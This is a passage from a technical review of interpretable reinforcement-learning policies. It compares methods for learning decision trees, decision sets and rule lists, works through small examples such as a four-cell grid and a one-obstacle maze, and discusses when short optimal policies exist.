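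Andriushchenko and colleagues' program, dtPAYNT, helps with some of these cases by searching through families of possible trees. For each family, it calculates the best policy that would be possible if the tree did not force groups of states to share an action. If even that policy is no better than the best tree found so far, the program discards the family. Otherwise, it checks whether any tree in the family can express the policy, and splits the family in two if none can.

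Andriushchenko and colleagues compared dtPAYNT with OMDT on 21 problems at depths 1 to 8, with 20 minutes for each search. The two did about equally well on the smaller problems. On several larger ones, dtPAYNT found trees within 1% of the optimum where OMDT hardly improved on random actions, so OMDT scored poorly there because its search missed good trees. For noughts and crosses, dtPAYNT found an optimal tree of depth 8 or less. On the 12 × 12 lake and the second computer network, it did not get close to the optimum even at depth 8. They conclude that good trees for these two problems have to be deeper. This is plausible, since two very different methods failed, but most of the searches ran out of time, so the results don't rule out a better tree within the depth limit.

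### Solving one step at a time

OMDT becomes slow on large problems because every state's frequency depends on those of other states. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, avoid this by improving a tree in rounds:

1. Calculate the return from every state under the present tree.
2. Find the tree whose actions would be best for one step if the agent followed the old tree afterwards.
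3. Make this the present tree, and repeat.
4. At the end, keep the tree with the highest return.

In step 2, the value of each action in each state is a fixed number, so the states affect one another only by sharing a tree. The search has to branch only on the tests and leaf actions, and it gets an upper bound by using the best available tree for each state separately. Ten processors can share this work. For a network protocol called firewire, with 4,093 states, Gurobi took 11,528 seconds for one such step, while SPOT's search took 15.9 seconds. On noughts and crosses and the tiger problem, neither method finished within about four hours.

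Faster steps did not always lead to better trees. With an hour per problem at depth 3, SPOT beat OMDT on five of nine problems and lost on four. On firewire, SPOT scored −0.01, no better than random, and OMDT scored 0.05. When the researchers started SPOT from the result of a five-minute OMDT search, it reached 0.64, which they report as a 1,202% improvement over OMDT. On csma, a smaller protocol, a 506% improvement was a rise from 0.0005 to 0.003, and both scores are practically the same as random choice. For noughts and crosses, Xiong and colleagues report about −1.01 for OMDT, far from Vos and Verwer's 0.43, so the two papers probably scale that problem differently.

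Xiong and colleagues prove that SPOT finds an optimal policy if some tree of the chosen size can express one. Restricting the policy to a tree of that size then loses no reward. If no such tree exists, finding the best tree in every round doesn't guarantee the best tree at the end. For example, suppose that in the four-cell grid a policy can't use any tests, and the agent can also rest, which keeps it in place and earns 0.1 per step outside the goal. Always resting is worth 10 from the top-left cell. Always going right or always going down leads to a wall and earns nothing.

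Suppose the method starts from "always right". If the agent will go right afterwards, the best shared action for one step is down, which seems to be worth 98.01 from the top-left cell. The new policy is "always down", which earns 0. In the next round, right looks best for the same reason. The method alternates between these two policies forever and never tries resting. SPOT's experiments include some randomness that may break such cycles, but this doesn't restore the guarantee. Grand-Clément and colleagues avoided the problem for ventilators by working backwards from the last decision, which isn't possible when the same tree must be used at every step.

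### From trees to decision sets

The tree scores in these experiments are lower bounds for decision sets, because the best set of eight rules with up to three conditions each does at least as well as the best tree of depth 3. However, the losses proven for trees are not proven for decision sets. For example, the best tree of depth 2 scores 0.06 in 3D navigation, but all its paths begin with the same test. A set of four rules with two conditions each could test different variables in every rule and might do better.

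Much of the machinery could carry over too. VIPER's weights would work with any rule learner that accepts weighted examples. In OMDT, only the constraints that describe tests, paths and leaves are specific to trees. To search for decision sets, one could replace them with variables for the conditions and action of each rule, and require

$$r_{i,s}+c_{i,a}-1\le\pi_{s,a}$$

where $r_{i,s}$ is 1 if rule i applies in state s, and $c_{i,a}$ is 1 if the rule gives action a. A further constraint would assign the default action wherever no rule applies. Since each state must have exactly one action, two rules with different actions could never apply in the same state. The search would then find the best set without conflicts, and readers would need no tie-breaking function. Vos and Verwer tested only trees, so it is unknown how quickly a solver could handle this version.

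Verification would also work for rules with simple thresholds, because each rule covers a region with straight boundaries. Repairing a decision set would be less convenient than repairing a tree or a decision list. Bastani and colleagues added a test at the top of their Pong tree that overrides everything below it, and in a decision list this test would become a new first line. In a decision set, the new rule would conflict with any old rule that gives a different action in the same region, so a person would have to add an exception to each of those rules before running the proof again.

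## Learning readable policies from reward alone

VIPER needs a good expert to copy, and OMDT needs every transition probability of the MDP. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs neither, but it seldom works for learning rule-based policies without major changes.

### Why rules have no useful gradient

PPO and similar algorithms adjust each weight of a network slightly in the direction that raises the return. The gradient gives this direction by measuring how steeply the return rises or falls as each weight changes. The gradient is useful because a small change in a weight slightly changes the probability of each action.

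A small change in a rule usually leaves the policy unchanged. On the four-cell grid, the cells lie at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, so the test "is x at most 1?" gives the same policy with any threshold between those values. That policy has a value of 98.01 from the top-left cell. If the threshold reaches 1.5, the agent goes right everywhere and earns 0. The gradient is zero except at these sudden jumps, so it gives a learning algorithm no direction for improving the threshold. The choice between testing x and testing y has no gradient either, because no test lies halfway between them.

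A rule also covers many states. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* that changing a test near the top of a tree can send many states down different paths. The agent may then visit different states in the next round of training, which changes the data it learns from. Decision sets should be somewhat less fragile, because editing a rule affects only the states it covers before or after the edit. In a set of ten rules, those states can still be a large share of the total.

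### Asking questions as actions

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* avoids the need for the missing gradient by changing the problem. The agent starts each decision knowing only the range of values each feature can take. It can either take an ordinary action or test whether a feature is at most some value, which narrows that feature's range. After an ordinary action, the state changes as usual and the ranges reset. Each test adds a fixed reward ζ, normally slightly negative to discourage long series of tests.

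Kohler and colleagues apply this to the four-cell grid, where the agent can ask whether x is at most 1 or whether y is at most 1. One episode goes like this:

| Step | Cell | Known range of x | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Top left | 0 to 2 | Ask whether x is at most 1 (yes) | ζ |
| 1 | Top left | 0 to 1 | Go right | 0 |
| 2 | Top right | 0 to 2 | Ask whether x is at most 1 (no) | ζ |
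| 3 | Top right | 1 to 2 | Go down | 0 |
| 4 | Goal | 0 to 2 | Ask whether x is at most 1 (no) | ζ |
| 5 | Goal | 1 to 2 | Go down | 1 |

Steps 4 and 5 then repeat forever. To extract the tree, we give the policy the full ranges and record the action it selects. If the action is a question, it becomes a test in the tree, and we repeat the process for each answer until every branch ends in an ordinary action. Here the result is the familiar tree with one test. A neural network can select the actions during training, and the tree will match it exactly as long as the network's only input is the ranges.

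A 2021 driving experiment shows why learning from reward can work better than copying an expert. A car travels 50 units along a three-lane road. The first lane gives 10% less reward, and the other two have potholes that subtract 5 points each. The expert weaves between lanes to avoid them, but a small tree that imitates the expert poorly hits potholes. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* reports that trees learned from reward used the first lane when they were too small to avoid the potholes. Without a depth limit, the best version of this method averaged 49.2 out of 50, compared with 46.3 for VIPER, which imitates an expert. In a manufacturing task, both methods achieved the best possible return, but the trees learned from reward had an average depth of 3.9 instead of 6.0.

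### The problem of hidden states

The method must hide the agent's coordinates from the policy, because an agent that could see them would not need to ask about them. Until the agent asks a question, all four cells look the same. Kohler and colleagues show that learning a tree this way is equivalent to solving a partially observable MDP with a deterministic policy that has no memory. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard, as Petrik and Luss also found for policies with grouped states.

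Hidden states undermine Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state and takes the best one. When the agent knows only the ranges, the value Q-learning has to estimate for an action is an average over all the cells where the agent might be, weighted by how often it visits them. If the agent changes its action after one answer, the weights change, and the value of every other action may change too.

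The best policy may also be random, and algorithms that adjust action probabilities tend to find such policies. The table shows returns on the grid when every question earns a reward of 0.5 and the agent starts in a random cell.

| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Always go right, without asking | 49.8 |
| Ask questions forever | 50.0 |
| Ask both questions before every move | 65.5 |
| Ask about x, then also about y if x is at most 1 | 73.7 |
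| Ask only about x before every move | 73.9 |
| Toss a coin between right and down, without asking | 98.3 |

Kohler and colleagues count each question as a full time step, so an agent that keeps asking collects the goal's reward only every second step, which is why they have to reward questions. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* discounts questions separately, so they need not delay rewards. With that scoring and a tiny penalty for questions, the one-test tree would earn almost 99.0 and beat the coin. Kohler and colleagues' scoring therefore makes the grid experiment harder in one respect.

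### How often learning succeeded

Kohler and colleagues tested Q-learning, the closely related Sarsa, and a policy-gradient method. They also tested "asymmetric" versions, which use the agent's true cell to evaluate actions during training but produce a policy that depends only on the ranges. They tried 100 values between 0 and 1 for the question reward, with 100 runs for each. The algorithms most often learned a policy of always taking the same action and never asking a question. The asymmetric versions of Q-learning and Sarsa found the best tree more often than the ordinary versions.

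The researchers then set the reward for questions at 0.5 and varied the algorithms' settings, such as how fast they learn and how much they explore. They ran Q-learning ten times with each of 192 combinations of settings, for a million steps per run. It found the best one-test tree in about 3% of runs. When it was given the agent's cell, it found the best policy in about 50% of runs, whether or not the task included questions.

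These percentages combine good and bad settings, which helps explain why even the ordinary task reaches only 50%. With their best settings, asymmetric Q-learning and asymmetric Sarsa each found the tree in all ten runs. So it is possible to learn a tree from reward on this four-cell grid, but finding those settings meant trying 768 combinations.

To check whether hidden states caused the failures, Kohler and colleagues turned the grid into a classification task. The agent labels one of four points, and the next point is random regardless of the label, so the ranges contain all the information the agent needs. All three standard algorithms consistently found the best tree. This task also requires no planning, which could have made it easier. But Q-learning also did far better when the agent could see its cell and still had to plan, so hidden states are the most likely explanation.

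Kohler and colleagues also repeated a 2021 cart-pole experiment, using trees of depth 2 and a maximum score of 200. The original paper, *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, reports averages of at least 198 for its own method and 200 for VIPER. In the new runs, the best setup for learning from reward averaged 139, while a typical copied tree scored 185. One directly learned tree reached 175, but the most common ones always pushed the cart in the same direction or kept repeating the same test. The original paper describes limiting a tree's depth by forbidding further tests after a set number in a row. Kohler and colleagues instead ended the episode or gave a penalty, which may account for some of the difference.

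Kohler and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on copying experts or on training trees whose shape is fixed in advance. Their evidence comes mostly from one tiny grid and one way of turning tree-building into actions. They expect the results to extend to other readable forms but did not test decision sets. Copying can also fail on the same grid. A tree with one test can give only two actions, so it cannot exactly copy an expert that happens to go left in the goal and therefore uses three. DAgger and VIPER found the best tree more often when the expert chose at random between equally good actions.

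### Training soft tests and making them hard

Another approach gives the tree a gradient by blurring its tests. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, replace each yes-or-no test with

$$\mu(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\beta\cdot s-\varphi)}}$$

Here β·s is a weighted sum of all the features, φ is a threshold and α controls how sharp the test is. If μ is 0.7, the tree takes 70% of its answer from the "yes" branch and 30% from the "no" branch. PPO can train such a tree because a small change in any parameter slightly changes the action probabilities.

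The trained tree is hard to read because every test uses every feature and every branch contributes to the action. A simplified version keeps only the feature with the largest weight in each test, restores the yes-or-no threshold and uses the most likely action at each leaf. Decision lists were simplified in the same way. The table compares average returns before and after simplification (higher is better).

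| Task | Soft tree | Hard tree | Soft list | Hard list | Neural network | Copied tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 414.4 | 500 | 66.3 |
| Lunar Lander | 97.9 | −88.0 | 84.5 | −78.4 | 87.7 | −280.9 |
| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 | −36.4 | −32.3 | −39.8 | −86.7 | −67.9 |
| StarCraft II battle | 6.6 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 0.7 | 6.6 | −3.0 |

The conversion barely affects the performance of the cart-pole tree but ruins both policies in Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft. If a landing decision depends on tilt and speed together, a test that keeps only tilt will often be wrong. When Baugh and colleagues replaced their rule network's learned weights with 6, 0 or −6, the network lost some of its return for a similar reason.

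These losses do not show how much performance must be given up for interpretability, because the algorithm searched for the best soft tree, and a very different hard tree of the same size might land the spacecraft well. The hard trees beat the copied trees on every task, but Silva and colleagues trained the copies only on an expert's recorded actions, without DAgger's corrections. The neural network scores are now dated, and the network's poor result on wildfires reflects its training more than what networks can do.

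Marton and colleagues avoid the conversion with a method called SYMPOL. The tree uses hard tests on single features whenever the agent acts, and the algorithm treats those tests as smooth only when it calculates how to adjust the tree. This makes the gradient approximate, but the tree that people read afterwards is the same one that earned the rewards during training.

Training is still unstable, so Marton and colleagues collect more experience between updates as the policy improves, and combine more of it in each update. They report trees averaging 50 nodes and returns close to those of neural networks on most tasks. About half the nodes are leaves, so a typical tree would become roughly 25 rules, more than many readers could keep in mind. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) also ranks SYMPOL consistently among the best readable methods, with its clearest leads in Lunar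 Lander and a pendulum task.

### Growing a new tree in every round

A tree's tests have no useful gradient, but the action probabilities in its leaves do. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, use this in an algorithm called DTPO:

1. Start with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability.
2. Let the agent act for 10,000 steps, and estimate how much better or worse each action turned out than expected.
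3. For each recorded state, raise the probabilities of actions that did well and lower those of actions that did badly.
4. Grow a completely new tree to predict these adjusted probabilities. Keep it if it improves the training score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 1,500 rounds. Every ten rounds, test a version that always takes its most likely action, and at the end return the best version.

Step 4 replaces the whole tree, so it can remove a poor test at the top. But each batch of data must cover everything the old tree could do, or the new tree will lose part of it.

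Vos and Verwer limited trees to 16 leaves and compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks. VIPER's expert was a DQN. The table shows average returns for some of the tasks, and higher is again better.

| Task | VIPER | DTPO | DQN network | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 367.1 | 493.8 | 305.6 | 492.6 |
| Cart-pole, starting with the pole down | 444.0 | 413.6 | 599.1 | 517.1 |
| Pendulum | −207.5 | −628.5 | −153.8 | −149.3 |
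| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 3D navigation | 0.00 | 49.30 | 0.00 | 53.20 |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Tiger and antelope | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

VIPER scored higher on ten of the 17 tasks and DTPO on seven. With only three runs per method, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The largest gaps come from the underlying learning algorithms. In 3D navigation, the expert that VIPER copied was useless. On the frozen lake, the PPO network almost never reached the goal, and DTPO, which learns in a similar way, also did badly. A researcher who can't tell in advance which algorithm suits a task could try both and keep the better tree.

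Trees also narrowly beat both networks at cart-pole, where the DQN network scored far below the maximum of 500. In noughts and crosses, DTPO's tree scored 0.12 less than the better network, possibly because of the size limit, the search or both. When Vos and Verwer varied the size limit, the best trees were nearly optimal with four leaves in cart-pole and eight on the 4 × 4 frozen lake, but needed at least 64 leaves when the pole started pointing down.

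### Evolving rule lists

A search that only compares finished policies needs no gradient. *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) evolves decision lists this way. It starts with 200 random lists and runs each for five episodes. A list's score is its average return minus a penalty for each condition. The best quarter produce the next generation by exchanging lines and randomly changing features, thresholds and actions. An archive keeps the best list for each combination of length and typical threshold, so that one successful design doesn't displace all the others.

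In cart-pole, the search took five generations and less than four seconds to find a single rule that earned the maximum of 500: if the pole's angle is above −0.02 and its angular velocity is above −0.30, push right; otherwise push left. For Mountain Car, it produced this list:

1. If velocity is above 0, push right.
2. Else if position is between 0.30 and 0.60 and velocity is above −0.07, push left.
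3. Else if position is above 0.30, push right.
4. Else if position is below 0.60, push left.
5. Else if velocity is above −0.03, push right.
6. Else push left.

Most lines in this list have no effect. Any car that gets past line 3 has a position of at most 0.30, so line 4 always applies and the last two lines are never reached. Line 3 applies only to a car rolling backwards at its top speed of 0.07 just below the goal, where it has no room to reach that speed. The list therefore reduces to "if velocity is above 0, push right; otherwise push left", or "push the way the car is already moving".

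The list for Acrobot, in which a robot must swing up a two-part arm, can also be shortened without changing the policy. Its first rule can never apply because it requires the sine of an angle to be below −4, and its last rule gives the same action as the default. Shahnazari and colleagues nevertheless describe each of the three rules as a distinct part of the robot's behaviour. The table compares the lists' average returns with those of a DQN.

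| Task | Evolved list | DQN network | Printed size | Size without useless parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 1 rule, 2 conditions | 1 rule, 2 conditions |
| Mountain Car | −88.7 | −108.2 | 5 rules, 7 conditions | 1 rule, 1 condition |
| Acrobot | −75.1 | −94.2 | 3 rules, 7 conditions | 1 rule, 2 conditions |

Each shortened list, together with its default, is also a decision set without conflicts. Very short decision sets can therefore perform well on these three tasks, even though the penalty for conditions did not remove all the useless ones.

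The evolved lists' lead over DQN is less convincing. The lists come from single runs, and the paper reports the network's Mountain Car score when it passed the success threshold of −110, so more training might have raised it. In Acrobot, Vos and Verwer trained a DQN network to −65.8, well above the evolved list's score.

### Searching for short programs

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, search for programs that schedule factory jobs. Each job is a series of operations on particular machines, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. Factories often use simple priority rules for this, such as "shortest operation first". Hu and colleagues' program decides which of five such rules to use at each step. One of the programs they found is:

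- If 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST is above 0, choose the job with the most work remaining.
- Else if −1.11 − 0.24·LD + 1.66·AM + 1.35·AO − 1.98·JD + 1.46·ST is above 0, choose the job with the fewest operations remaining.
- Else choose the shortest operation.

AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available. LD, JD and ST measure the balance of machine loads, remaining job times and shortest remaining operations, respectively.

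The search changes a random part of the program, then tunes the numbers in each new version by Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier trials to choose promising values. It keeps the version that finishes the jobs earliest. The table shows how much longer the resulting schedules take than the best known ones.

| Jobs × machines | Best single priority rule | PPO network choosing rules | Program, 100 episodes | Program, 10,000 episodes | Network generating whole schedules | CP-SAT solver |
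|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 9.1% | 6.5% | 0.02% |
| 30 × 20 | 23.4% | 20.8% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 4.2% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

The program beat the PPO network in all 16 groups of problems that Hu and colleagues tested, although both chose from the same five rules. They suggest that PPO struggles because the only reward comes at the end of a schedule, while their search needs only that final result. The network that generates whole schedules beat the program in 12 of the 16 groups. Hu and colleagues trained a new program for each scheduling problem, so the scores do not measure how well one program would handle a new set of jobs.

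These programs are short, but their conditions, like some of ORCAID's, are hard to put into words. Hu and colleagues asked a language model, ChatGPT-4.1, to explain a finished program and found that it could identify the most important features. A language model could also write candidate programs for such a search to test by their returns.

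## When a small policy can be optimal

An experiment can show that a short policy does well on one task, but says little about tasks nobody has tried. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, prove a result for a whole family of tasks. An agent must reach a goal in as few steps as possible without entering any of k box-shaped obstacles. For every such maze in d dimensions, there is an optimal policy in the form of a decision tree whose depth is

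$$O(\log k+2^d)$$

The O means the depth grows no faster than this expression, up to a constant factor. In a flat maze, d is 2, so doubling the number of obstacles adds only a few tests to each decision.

### Shortest paths along a grid of lines

In two dimensions, the agent moves one unit up, down, left or right on an unlimited plane. The sides of the obstacles run parallel to the axes, and the agent may walk along them. The policy works like this:

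1. Extend every side of every obstacle into a line across the whole plane, and draw a vertical and a horizontal line through the goal.
2. For each point where two lines cross, calculate the shortest distance to the goal along the lines.
3. Find the region between the lines that contains the agent. A binary search does this by comparing x with the middle vertical line, then with the middle of the remaining ones, and so on. It then does the same for y.
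4. For each corner of that region, add the agent's distance to the corner and the corner's distance to the goal. Go to the corner with the lowest total, then continue from crossing to crossing.

This is optimal because all obstacle sides lie on the lines, so each region is either completely free or completely blocked. Inside a free region, five steps right and three steps up take the agent to the same place in any order. Any shortest path can therefore shift sideways onto the lines without getting longer. Mansour and colleagues make these shifts one at a time to show that at least one shortest path leaves the agent's region through a corner and then runs between crossings.

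### A maze with one obstacle

Suppose the goal is at (0, 0) and a single obstacle fills the space between x = 2 and x = 6 and between y = −3 and y = 5. The vertical lines are at 0, 2 and 6 and the horizontal lines at −3, 0 and 5, which gives nine crossings. An agent at (9, 3) is to the right of the obstacle, in a region with two corners:

| Corner | Steps to the corner | Steps from there to the goal | Total |
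|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 5) | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| (6, 0) | 6 | 12 | 18 |

The agent should go over the top of the obstacle. For any other position (x, y) in this region, the lower corner is at least as good if

$$(x-6)+y+12\;\le\;(x-6)+(5-y)+11$$

which simplifies to y ≤ 2. The whole maze has an optimal decision set with five rules and a default:

- If x is below 0, go right.
- If x is 0 and y is above 0, go down.
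- If x is 0 and y is below 0, go up.
- If x is at least 6 and y is above 2 but below 5, go up.
- If x is at least 6 and y is above −3 but at most 2, go down.
- Otherwise, go left.

No two rules overlap, and a reader can see that they take the agent around the nearer end of the obstacle and then line it up with the goal. Limiting the policy to this form does not worsen its performance here.

The general method produces a much larger tree, with 79 leaves, for the same maze because it treats every region, edge and crossing separately. Mansour and colleagues point out that their tree is not necessarily the smallest.

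### Short paths through a large tree

The theorem guarantees a shallow tree, but a shallow tree can still contain very many tests. With ten obstacles and the goal, there can be up to 21 lines in each direction and 21 × 21 = 441 crossings. The table shows how fast depth and size grow in two dimensions if each comparison with a line has three possible results (less, equal or greater).

| Obstacles | Crossings, at most | Tests for one decision, at most | Leaves in the whole tree, at most |
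|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 89 |
| 10 | 441 | 13 | about 5,500 |
| 100 | 40,401 | 19 | about 520,000 |

A person could carry out 13 tests in a minute or two, but nobody could grasp a policy with 5,500 leaves as a whole. A smaller tree may exist for a particular maze, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

With more dimensions, even a single decision can require many comparisons. A region in ten dimensions can have 1,024 corners, and finding the best one takes 1,023 comparisons. Mansour and colleagues suggest that drug treatment could be seen as such a maze, with one dimension for each drug and obstacles for forbidden doses. They reduce the number of corners for an agent that starts with most of its coordinates at zero. For a patient who takes two of ten drugs, there would be only four corners to compare.

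The tests are also harder to understand than those in an ordinary tree. In the one-obstacle maze, the comparison reduced to a threshold on y, but comparing diagonally opposite corners of a region gives a test on x + y or x − y. Every comparison also contains distances calculated in advance, such as the 11 and 12 above. A reader can use these numbers but can't check them without working out the rest of the route. In Lipton's terms, each decision is simulatable, but its constants have no intuitive explanation on their own.

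### Is the maze tree interpretable?

Mansour and colleagues call decision trees the gold standard of interpretable models and measure a policy's complexity by the number of steps needed to reach a decision. They also note that an agent has to search the tree only once, at the start. The agent then receives instructions such as "go left while x is above 6" and can find each later instruction in a fixed amount of time. Someone following a single journey would see the policy as a short list of directions.

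In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) object that the maze paper calls its policy interpretable just because it is a tree, without evaluating the claim. They cite user studies in which people found plain decision trees easier to understand than models with equations, a group that includes trees that test weighted sums, like those in the maze paper.

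Their method uses two measurements in place of human readers. They rewrite each policy as plain program code without loops or shortcuts, then measure the time it takes to choose an action, which represents the work of following one decision, and the size of the code, which represents the work of reading the whole policy. They applied this to a large collection of trees, linear formulas and small networks that they had trained to imitate experts. Trees were easier than networks when measured by time, but networks could be easier when measured by size. No form offered the best compromise between return and simplicity on every task. The best was a small network in Lunar Lander and a tree in Pong.

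Kohler and colleagues did not measure the maze trees, but the table above suggests that these would do well on time and badly on size. The theorem still holds, but their criticism challenges the paper's conclusion that mazes have no tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability, because that conclusion depends on accepting depth as the measure of interpretability.

### Which mazes the theorem covers

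The theorem also holds if each move fails with a fixed probability and leaves the agent where it was. If a fifth of all moves fail, every route takes 1.25 times as long on average, so the best route stays the same.

Mansour and colleagues' theorem about mazes doesn't cover an agent that may slip sideways, because a short route past a dangerous place may then be worse than a longer one. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' example of a slippery maze, the only optimal policy needed a tree of depth 4. On a larger maze, maze-7, their best tree had a normalised return of 0.76 and was 25 times smaller than a tree that copied an optimal policy exactly. They list maze-7 among the problems where good trees need a depth of more than 8. Mansour and colleagues leave other kinds of noise as an open problem, as well as whether similar theorems hold for tasks other than mazes.

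### The argument from many good models

Rudin's argument that a large Rashomon set probably includes a simple model doesn't depend on the geometry of a task. The four-cell grid illustrates the argument for policies. Of its 256 policies, eight are optimal from every cell, because two actions are equally good in the top-left cell and all four are equally good in the goal. Two of the eight fit in a tree with one test. If the goal gave a reward only for going left, just two optimal policies would remain, and neither would fit in such a tree.

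*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) presents an early version of the argument, for predictions. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, sets out the steps:

1. Noise, meaning outcomes that the inputs don't fully determine, makes it harder to tell good models apart and favours simpler kinds of model.
2. Many models therefore have nearly the same accuracy, including whole groups of models that closely resemble one another.
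3. Simple models can closely approximate complicated ones, so each of these groups contains a simple model.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) provides some direct evidence for this in prediction. It found that across 19 datasets, the share of trees and linear models with good accuracy fell as the models became more complex.

Each step needs a separate check before it can apply to policies.

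Rudin acknowledges that the effect may be weaker in problems without noise, such as recognising a chair in a picture, where large neural networks do best. Many sequential tasks are similar to these problems. The next state may be random, but if the MDP is known, the best action in each state is fixed and an algorithm can calculate it. The argument is more convincing for noisy problems, such as learning a treatment policy from a few hundred patient records.

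**Groups of similar models.** Two policies that agree almost everywhere can earn completely different returns, as the grid showed, so the policies close to a good one are not all good. By contrast, classifiers that agree on 99% of cases differ in accuracy by at most one percentage point.

When the return is discounted, any policy that takes an optimal action in every state is optimal, so exact ties are safe to use. Near ties are riskier. In the grid's top-right cell, going left once and acting well afterwards loses only about 2% of the return, but a policy that always goes left there and right in the top-left cell never reaches the goal. The same problem arises when the only aim is to reach a goal eventually. Going left is then harmless if the agent later comes back and goes down, so a list of acceptable actions could include it. *dtControl 2.0* (2021) warns that choosing one action per state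 from such a list can break the original guarantee.

Whether a simple model is a good approximation depends on the task and on the inputs its rules may use. The approximation fails completely in the switches example below.

### Evidence from sequential tasks

The clearest evidence that a choice of actions leads to simpler policies comes from engineering. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) started with controllers that list every safe action in each state. One of them runs two heaters to keep all ten rooms of a building within a temperature range. A tree that reproduced the full list needed 8,648 tests, and choosing one safe action at random for each state increased that to about 21,000.

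Their method instead chooses actions while it builds the tree. At each branch, it gives every state whichever of its safe actions is safe in the largest number of states there. The resulting tree had three tests and is equivalent to two thermostats:

- Turn on the first heater if the second room is at most 20.625 degrees.
- Turn on the second heater if the fifth room is at most 20.625 degrees.

The tree also showed that eight of the ten temperature sensors were unnecessary. In a cruise control system, a tree with a single test slowed the car when the car in front was far away, which revealed a mistake in the system model. The table shows the number of leaves in some of the trees.

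| Controller | States | All safe actions | Smallest safe action chosen beforehand | Actions chosen to simplify the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating, ten rooms | 26,244 | 8,649 | 2,704 | 4 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 494 | 282 | 2 |
| Helicopter | 280,539 | 3,174 | 677 | 115 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 169,195 | 95,417 | 21,598 |
| Aircraft | 2,135,056 | 456,929 | – | – |

The aircraft controller allows only one action in each state. The truck controller allows a choice, but its tree is still far too large to read. Having a choice of good actions therefore helps a great deal in some tasks but does not guarantee a readable policy. These controllers only have to stay within safe limits, and requiring them to earn the highest return would usually allow fewer actions.

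Andriushchenko and colleagues report comparable evidence for policies that maximise return. In one problem with a million states, a tree that copied a standard solver's optimal policy had 393,000 tests. Their search found an optimal policy with no tests, which always takes the same action, or a random one wherever that action isn't available. In another problem, with 1.5 million states, they cut a tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the optimal performance.

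A small tree can be enough when an optimal policy visits only a few states, when many states offer only one action, or when a random choice is as good as any other in many states. These conditions are features of particular tasks and don't involve noisy data, so they have to be checked for each task.

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) explicitly apply the Rashomon effect to policies, but they test something different. They trained 100 networks to copy an optimal policy for a taxi that has to complete five jobs, then calculated every state each network could reach. They found that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always finished, though some of these relied on their inputs to different degrees. The 82 networks are therefore one policy written in many ways, and a tree that describes what one of them does in those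 states describes them all. A simple policy can exist among many good ones only if the good ones choose different actions in some states.

Such differences appeared when Gross and colleagues increased the number of jobs. Among five of the networks, the probability of completing seven jobs ranged from 0 to 1. The networks had apparently learned different actions for states that never occurred in the original five-job task. A rule learner could shorten a policy for that task by choosing whichever actions in those states allow simpler rules, but the researchers did not try this.

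### Odd or even

Some tasks have a simple optimal policy that rules can't express briefly. Suppose an agent sees a panel of n switches and must go left if an odd number are on and right if an even number are on. A wrong turn ends the task without a reward.

As with the four signs in Tschernutter and colleagues' simulation, changing any one input reverses the right action, so a correct rule has to mention every switch and covers just one combination. Half of the 2ⁿ combinations have an odd count, so the number of rules for "left" is

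$$2^{\,n-1}$$

With ten switches, that is 512 rules with ten conditions each. Making "left" the default doesn't help, because "right" then needs 512 rules.

Approximate rules don't help either if every combination is equally likely. A rule that leaves out even one switch is right in exactly half the cases it covers. A set of non-overlapping rules of this kind is no more accurate than always going left.

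A tree for ten switches needs 1,024 leaves but has a depth of only 10. The policy is fairly simple by the measure used in the maze theorem, but someone who read the whole tree might never notice that it checks whether the number of switches turned on is odd.

If the policy may use "the count is odd" as an input, the 512 rules become one:

- If the count is odd, go left.
- Otherwise, go right.

The task and the optimal policy are the same as before, so the policy needed 512 rules because the available inputs suited the task poorly. A claim that a task has no short optimal policy is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which conditions the rules may use.

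Adding inputs can also make it trivial for a small policy to be optimal. With the input "left is the best action", every two-action task has an optimal policy with one rule. The count is a good input because a person can work it out and understand it. A person may not be able to do the same with inputs that a network has learned.

### Hard to evaluate, easy to act

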